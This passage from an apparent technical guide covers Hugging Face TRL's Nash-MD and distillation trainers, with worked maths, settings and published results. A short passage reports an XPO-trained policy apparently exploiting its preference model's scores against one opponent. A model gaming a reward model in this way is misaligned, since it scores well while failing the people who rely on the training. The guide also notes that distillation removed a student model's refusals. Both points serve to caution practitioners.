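Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. If it is trained on equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit is to give all three the same score. Equal scores provide no signal for moving a policy away from the reference model, even if the reference model writes A almost every time and two-thirds of raters prefer C to A.

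A preference model takes both responses at once, so it can represent the cycle. The goal becomes a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the preference model picks the winner. Here the equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time. Against an opponent that always writes A, this policy ties when it writes A, wins a third of the time with B and wins two-thirds of the time with C, for an average of one half.

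The equilibrium also changes smoothly as the population of raters changes. In a similar example, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes three types of rater in nearly equal numbers. A policy that maximises a fitted reward writes only one response, and a slight shift in the mix of raters makes it switch entirely to another response. The equilibrium keeps the probability of each of the three responses close to one third throughout. This variety makes sense for matters of taste, but not for a factual question with one right answer.

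### The Nash-MD update

Munos and colleagues add the usual penalty for distance from the reference model, for both players:

P_β(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

This version of the game has exactly one equilibrium. Nash-MD finds it by mirror descent, a method that updates probabilities by multiplying them and then rescaling so that they add up to 1. Each step has two parts, where η is the step size:

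π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

π_next(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp( η · P(y beats π_mix) )

The first line blends the policy with the reference model. The second raises the probability of responses that do well against the blend. For example, the policy in the cycle above might write A, B and C with probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, while the reference gives each a third. With η at 1 and β at 0.5, the blend gives them probabilities of 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. C beats the blend 56% of the time, A 50% and B 44%. The new policy's probabilities are 0.59, 0.19 and 0.22. C gains the most because it beats A, which the old policy overused.

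If the policy played against itself instead, it could keep circling the equilibrium. Many older methods deal with this by averaging all past policies, which is impractical when each one is a large language model. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest Nash-MD policy converges without this averaging, with a KL divergence from the equilibrium of at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)) after T steps. The proof treats the probability of each possible response as a separate number, which no neural network does. The bound is also loose. With β at 0.008, the value in their experiments, it is still about 12.5 after the 10,000 steps they trained for.

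For language models they use a simpler version, which takes one gradient step at a time. Hugging Face logs the two parts of TRL's loss as `loss/score` and `loss/kl`, and together they correspond to

L = −( P(y beats y′) − ½ ) · log π(y | x) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy generates y, and the mixture generates y′. A preference of 0.73 for y raises its log-probability with a weight of 0.23, a preference of 0.27 lowers it with the same weight, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The mixture's completion is used only for comparison. In the logs, `rewards/chosen` is always the score of the policy's completion and `rewards/rejected` that of the mixture's, regardless of which scored higher. A negative `rewards/margins` means that the policy's completions score lower than the mixture's on average.

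NashMDTrainer inherits a β of 0.1 from Online DPO, more than twelve times the value that Munos and colleagues chose after trying several. The preference term in the paper's gradient can't exceed ½, so a β of 0.1 cancels even a certain win once the policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference to write the completion. That is a modest change over hundreds of tokens. TRL may not weight the preference term and the β term in quite the same way, but it makes sense to try smaller values of β.

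### Setting mixture_coef

Computing the blend over every possible response isn't practical, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time. Suppose the policy gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.6. With a coefficient of 0.5, each token's weight is the square root of the product of its two probabilities, which gives 0.566 and 0.346. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.62 and 0.38.

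TRL's `mixture_coef` defaults to 0.5 and, like `alpha`, accepts a list with one value per epoch. Hugging Face describes it as the coefficient "for the model and reference model" without saying which one it weights. The distinction doesn't matter at 0.5, but at 0.125 the example gives 0.76 and 0.24 if the coefficient applies to the reference, as in the paper, and 0.45 and 0.55 if it applies to the policy. The installed version's source code is worth checking before changing the setting.

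The paper's results suggest that changing it could help. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with RLHF as the baseline, and had PaLM 2 Large compare the summaries. The coefficient here is the weight on the reference model:

| Coefficient | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% |
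| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (reference only) | 14.8% | 21.1% |

A small share of the reference model worked best, and TRL's default only tied RLHF. Sampling error is about two points, so the dip at 0.25 probably reflects differences between training runs, and the exact ranking of the low values is uncertain. The decline above 0.5 is much clearer. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately. They also say the comparison with RLHF is not a fair test of which is better, because the two methods learned from different feedback models.

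The last row is also a reason for caution with XPO, which compares the policy only with the reference model. In this experiment, a policy trained that way beat the starting model 94% of the time but lost heavily to every other trained model. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit the preference model's scores against one particular opponent. XPO has a different loss, so it may not share the problem, but beating the reference model is not enough to show that a run has gone well.

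### What Nash-MD offers without a preference model

Hugging Face's Nash-MD example used PairRM in April 2025, but the August 2026 version uses a reward model, which is now the only option. The reward model's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry rule, so they never form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is to write the highest-scoring response, as in ordinary reward maximisation. The main argument for Nash-MD therefore doesn't apply to TRL's current trainer.

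A smaller difference is that Nash-MD learns little from near-ties. If two completions differ in score by 0.01, the update has a weight of only 0.0025, while Online DPO treats the pair as a full win and a full loss. Very high scores also add little in Nash-MD. Against an opponent that scores 0, a completion that scores 4 wins 98.2% of the time and one that scores 8 wins 99.97%. The policy therefore gains less from text that the reward model greatly overrates, although this can't correct a reward model that ranks the two completions in the wrong order.

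Munos and colleagues also show that maximising wins and maximising scores can lead to different policies even when scores describe preferences perfectly. Suppose A scores 0, B scores 2.2 and C scores 0.69, and the policy must write A twice as often as B. This constraint stands in for a strong pull towards a reference model that does the same. Mixing A and B gives an average score of 0.73, slightly more than always writing C. But C beats the mixture 50.5% of the time, because B's high score raises the mixture's average more than its win rate. The difference is small, and no experiment in the paper measures how much it matters with a reward model.

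Nash-MD takes longer to train than XPO. According to Hugging Face's documentation, its half-billion-parameter example takes about one hour with XPO and three with Nash-MD on eight GPUs. Part of the reason is probably that every token from the mixture requires a pass through both models. The documentation doesn't present these times as a controlled benchmark, so the ratio may be different on other hardware or in newer versions.

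### Later work on Nash learning

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which is more recent than Nash-MD, studies models with shared parameters. This is closer to real training than treating each response's probability separately. The paper shows that a simple self-play method is equivalent to Online IPO and proves that its latest policy converges, but the analysis also suggests its stability may be limited. To address this, the paper introduces Nash Prox, which runs the self-play updates inside a proximal-point method to keep each stage of training close to the previous stage's policy. The paper also applies Nash Prox to language models.

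*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives another mirror-descent method whose latest policy converges. Its speed depends on how far the preferences are from an additive form, such as a difference between two scores. When they are close enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The method is therefore likely to be slow when preferences are strongly cyclic, which is also when Nash learning is most useful.

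In TRL, OnlineDPOTrainer with `loss_type="ipo"` is closest to the self-play method. It may also support real pairwise preferences, because it accepts Python functions. If a function receives both completions for a prompt in the same call, it could use a preference model to compare them and return 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The training labels could then contain cycles, which NashMDTrainer's reward model rules out. This depends on how the installed version of TRL groups completions before calling the function, so that is worth checking first.

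## Distilling a teacher with GKD

GKDTrainer trains a student model to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher model, which is usually larger. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard et al., 2023) proposed the method, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), to fix a mismatch between training and use.

Older distillation methods train the student on fixed texts that people or the teacher wrote in advance. The student learns to continue from good text, but in use it has to continue from its own, which may contain mistakes. Suppose it writes "3 × 4 = 7" early in a maths answer. If its training texts contained no such slips, it has never practised continuing from one, so a second mistake becomes more likely. With GKD, the student writes flawed answers like this during training and learns which tokens the teacher would have favoured at each point.

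### One training step

1. The trainer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than `lmbda`, the student writes new answers to the prompts in the batch. Otherwise the trainer takes the answers from the dataset.
2. The student and the teacher both process the same prompts and answers. At each position in an answer, each model gives a probability for every possible next token.
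3. The trainer measures the divergence between the two sets of probabilities at each position and averages over the answer.
4. The trainer updates the student to reduce that average. The teacher doesn't change.

Over many batches, this minimises

L = (1 − λ) · (average divergence on dataset answers) + λ · (average divergence on the student's answers)

TRL calls λ `lmbda`. The student learns only from fixed texts when it is 0 and only from texts it generates itself when it is 1. The default of 0.5 uses each kind for about half the batches. As in Online DPO, the update treats the sampled text as fixed data, so the student learns to pick better tokens in the situations it reaches but gets no direct credit for avoiding bad situations.

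With `seq_kd=True` and `lmbda=0`, the student trains on answers generated by the teacher. Hugging Face's *Generalized Knowledge Distillation Trainer* compares this to supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's output, but the student also trains on the teacher's probabilities for every token, which carry more information than the text alone. Generation is slower because the teacher is the larger model. With `lmbda=1`, the student generates all the answers, so `seq_kd` has no effect.

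### What beta changes

GKD's `beta` has nothing to do with the β of the preference trainers. It selects the divergence. If P is the teacher's distribution over the next token and Q is the student's, the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD_β(P, Q) = β · KL(P ‖ M) + (1 − β) · KL(Q ‖ M), where M = βP + (1 − β)Q

This formula gives zero for any pair of distributions when `beta` is 0 or 1, so TRL instead uses forward KL, KL(P ‖ Q), at 0 and reverse KL, KL(Q ‖ P), at 1. In the first KL example, the teacher's probabilities were 0.5 and 0.5 and the student's were 0.9 and 0.1. With those numbers and a `beta` of 0.5, M is (0.7, 0.3), the two KL terms are 0.087 and 0.116, and their average is about 0.10.

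| `beta` | Loss for this pair |
|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 1 (reverse KL) | 0.37 |

The loss is about twelve times as large when `beta` is 0 as when it is 0.1, although the two settings pull the student in similar directions. Loss curves from runs with different values of `beta` are therefore not comparable, and comparing the students on a task is better.

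Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability. If the student in the example cut its second token's probability to 0.001, forward KL would rise to 2.76, and it would keep rising without limit as that probability approached zero. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so a token the student has nearly dropped contributes little, and reverse KL would be only 0.69. If instead the teacher gave the two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 and the student gave each 0.5, forward KL would be 0.69 and reverse KL would be 2.76.

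Forward KL thus pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on part of that. A student that matched its teacher exactly would reach zero loss either way, but a small student usually can't. It may spread probability onto tokens the teacher would rarely choose if trained with forward KL, whereas reverse KL tends to make its text safer but less varied. At settings between forward and reverse KL, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, so no single token can dominate a batch.

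### The original results

Agarwal and colleagues used T5, a family of open Google models. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. All had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, which matters because the teacher's feedback isn't useful when a student's output is gibberish.

In the GKD paper's experiments, GKD on the students' own text improved the students 2.1 times as much as the older distillation methods on summarising news articles, 1.7 times as much on English-to-German translation and 1.9 times as much on school maths (GSM8K), averaged over the three student sizes. On summarisation, GKD with 5% of the articles and no human summaries beat standard distillation with the full dataset. On GSM8K, results improved steadily as the share of student-written text rose above 25%.

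The best divergence depended on the task:

| Task | What worked |
|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.5 or 0.9 for quality at a sampling temperature of 1; little difference when always taking the likeliest token |
| Translation | values between 0 and 1, with 0.1 in the main comparison |
| GSM8K | forward KL, with reverse KL also strong |
| Following general instructions | reverse KL, well ahead of forward KL |

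The last task had the smallest gains. The student's accuracy rose by two percentage points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by one on MMLU, a set of exam questions. On MMLU, the teacher had started about 17 points ahead of the student.

Hugging Face suggests a `lmbda` of 0.5 and a `beta` of 0.5 to reproduce the paper's summarisation setting. The paper tested this variant among others, but its main results used only student-written text, which means a `lmbda` of 1. That is the better starting point for a student that already writes reasonable answers.

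### Newer and larger tests

The T5 teacher solved only 27.9% of GSM8K problems, so those experiments can't show much about modern reasoning models. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, is more useful. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 60% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, after fine-tuning on 400,000 answers from a reasoning model. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%.

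Thinking Machines Lab estimates that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would take 2 million answers and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times if someone also has to generate the answers. The 2 million figure extends a trend line and isn't a measured result. The same study quotes a comparison from the Qwen3 technical report, in which both methods start from a similar model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
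|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions. Distillation scored higher on both tests with a tenth of the GPU hours, though that figure leaves out the training of the teacher. Distillation therefore saves compute for anyone who can download a good teacher, but this result doesn't mean it can replace reinforcement learning in producing one.

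In a second experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the trained model into the original starting model. Distillation recovered the maths score in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. This is probably because a reward gives one number for a whole answer, whereas a teacher shows which tokens went wrong. Reinforcement learning also has to find a good strategy that distillation only has to copy.

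The teacher can also be an older copy of the student. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, which taught it new facts but damaged its ability to follow instructions. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts.

| Model | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
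| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost behaviour without erasing the new knowledge. In TRL, this only requires naming the old checkpoint as the teacher.

These experiments used reverse KL on the student's own text, which corresponds to a `lmbda` of 1 and a `beta` of 1. Their implementation differs slightly from TRL's because it estimates the divergence from only the tokens the student generated, while GKDTrainer compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. The results therefore support the general method more directly than they support TRL's code.

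Large developers now use the method widely. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra both merge several specialist models, usually the same size as the student, into one student. GLM-5's training uses earlier checkpoints as teachers to recover skills lost in later training. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning while keeping its performance, with no task reward.

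### What can go wrong

**Different vocabularies.** GKD compares the two models' probabilities token by token, so they need the same vocabulary, which a Llama student and a Qwen teacher don't have. Hugging Face's *General Online Logit Distillation (GOLD) Trainer* describes GOLDTrainer, which handles different vocabularies by lining up the stretches of text that the two tokenizers split differently. If "Hugging Face" is one token for the student and two for the teacher, GOLD multiplies the teacher's probabilities at the first token by the probability it gives to the second. If the teacher gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the merged token gets 0.54.

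GOLD's basic loss then sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and compares the sorted lists, so it can miss disagreements about specific tokens. If the teacher gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 while the student gives the reverse, the sorted lists are identical and the loss is zero. Setting `uld_use_hybrid_loss=True` compares tokens directly wherever the vocabularies match and sorts only the rest. It is off by default but worth turning on. Users also have to set `use_uld_loss=True` and name the teacher's tokenizer in `teacher_tokenizer_name_or_path`.

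Google's Gemma 2 limits the size of its raw scores with soft capping. With the wrong attention code, the scores become NaN ("not a number"), which ruins the run. Hugging Face's fix is to load the model with `attn_implementation="kernels-community/flash-attn2"`. The student and teacher load separately, so if both are Gemma models, both need this setting.

**Short answers.** The default `max_new_tokens` is 128, too few for most worked solutions. Truncation does less harm here than in Online DPO, because the teacher's feedback on the first 128 tokens is still valid. But the student gets no practice at finishing its own long answers. The inherited `max_length` of 1,024 may also need raising:

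```python
training_args = GKDConfig(
    output_dir="gkd-maths",
    lmbda=1.0,
    beta=1.0,             # reverse KL
    max_new_tokens=1024,
    max_length=2048,      # prompts of up to 1,024 tokens
)
```

GKDTrainer keeps both the student and the teacher in memory. The teacher needs no gradients, but the weights of a 7-billion-parameter teacher still take about 14 GB at 16-bit precision. The output probabilities also take memory, since with a vocabulary of 150,000, each model produces 150 million of them for a single 1,000-token text. A smaller batch reduces the memory needed for the probabilities but not for the teacher's weights.

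If `teacher_model_name_or_path` is empty, the configuration uses the student's own model as the teacher. A loss that starts near zero is a sign of this.

**Teacher errors.** Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's text. That text can still be wrong if the teacher is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues note that distillation alone may not make summaries more accurate, since large models also hallucinate. They added a reward for summaries that the source article supports, and the student became more factually consistent than a teacher twelve times its size. GKDTrainer has no reward argument, so TRL users would need a separate training stage to add one.

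Students can also copy the form of a teacher's answers without getting the content right. In Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model refused to explain how to make a fire. After 150 steps with a larger Gemma 4 as its teacher, it gave detailed instructions. But these listed black rocks among the materials to light with a magnifying glass and included flint in a bow drill, which works by friction. The teacher's answer had neither mistake. Distillation can also change a model's safety behaviour, as it did here when the student stopped refusing, so it makes sense to test refusals before and after a run.

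### DistillationTrainer and the "40x" figure

Hugging Face introduced DistillationTrainer in April 2026 for teachers with more than 100 billion parameters, which rarely fit in memory alongside the student. It uses the same loss as GKDTrainer but makes three changes to speed up training.

The main one is a generation buffer. To save memory, trainers often process one example at a time and add up the gradients over many examples before updating the weights. The earlier code also generated the student's answers one at a time. Since the weights don't change until the update, the buffer can generate all the answers together and they are still on-policy.

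| Examples per update | One at a time | Together | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 s | 1.3 s | 1.9× |
| 8 | 10.1 s | 1.4 s | 7.3× |
| 32 | 40.3 s | 1.7 s | 23.6× |
| 64 | 80.4 s | 1.9 s | 41.7× |

The table shows generation times, although Hugging Face describes the result as training up to 40 times faster. The student still trains on the answers one at a time. If training on 64 examples took 30 seconds, the whole step would fall from about 110 seconds to 32, a speed-up of about 3.5 times. Runs that update after every few examples gain less.

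The other two changes help when the teacher runs on a separate server. The server now collects requests for up to 5 milliseconds and processes them together, which cut the longest waits by a factor of about 10. It also sends log-probabilities as binary data instead of nested lists of text, which reduced responses to about a fifth of their size and cut delays by another 25%.

With this setup, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student gained more than 39 points on AIME 2025. A 235-billion-parameter teacher scored almost 10 points higher than a 30-billion-parameter one, but their students finished at similar levels. The student's GPQA-Diamond score also fell by about 10% after step 40 with the larger teacher, but stayed fairly stable with the smaller one. Hugging Face suspects that the student was too small to benefit from the stronger teacher. The experiment covered only one student and one kind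 of task, but trying the smaller teacher first is sensible.

### Choosing between GKDTrainer and its successors

`DistillationTrainer` changed before it became stable. Hugging Face's *Distillation Trainer*, from June 2026, still listed `lmbda`, a `loss_top_k` setting to compare only the most likely tokens, and options for a teacher server. By August, Hugging Face described the stable class as the case where the student always generates the text. Scripts from April therefore need other changes besides a new import path.

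| | GKDTrainer | DistillationTrainer (stable) | AsyncDistillationTrainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | student, dataset or teacher | student | student |
| `lmbda` and `seq_kd` | yes | no | no |
| Teacher | local | local | one or more servers |
| Tokens compared | all | all, in chunks to save memory | a small selection |
| vLLM generation | no | yes | yes |
| Status | experimental | stable | experimental |

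Another small difference is that the newer trainers' limit on answer length is `max_completion_length`, not `max_new_tokens`.

AsyncDistillationTrainer generates answers in the background while the student trains. According to Hugging Face's *Async Distillation*, it discards answers more than four weight updates old by default. The trainer can also send each prompt to one of several specialist teachers, chosen by a `teacher_id` column in the dataset.

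Its `beta` setting affects which tokens the loss covers. At the default of 0, the loss covers the teacher's eight most likely tokens, the token the student wrote and a combined entry for the rest. At any other value, the only individual tokens it uses are the teacher's most likely token and the one the student wrote. Reverse KL is therefore a much rougher approximation here than in DistillationTrainer. A teacher with a different vocabulary may train the student on the wrong tokens without raising an error. In the logs, `jsd` should fall as the student approaches the teacher, but if `entropy` collapses at the same time, the student's output is probably just becoming less varied.

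For new projects with a teacher that fits in memory and shares the student's vocabulary, DistillationTrainer is the better choice. It is faster, has a stable interface, and trains on text written by the student, which the evidence supports. For a larger teacher, the options are AsyncDistillationTrainer, which generates text in the background, and ServerDistillationTrainer, which doesn't.

GKDTrainer still makes sense for reproducing older runs or for mixing student-written text with a fixed dataset, for example when the student's own answers are too poor to learn from. An alternative is to fine-tune on the dataset first and then switch to DistillationTrainer, which is close to what Thinking Machines Lab did. GOLDTrainer also accepts `lmbda`, `seq_kd` and `beta`, uses the ordinary GKD loss when the student's and teacher's vocabularies match, and supports vLLM. It is also experimental, but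 it will probably be faster than GKDTrainer for long answers.
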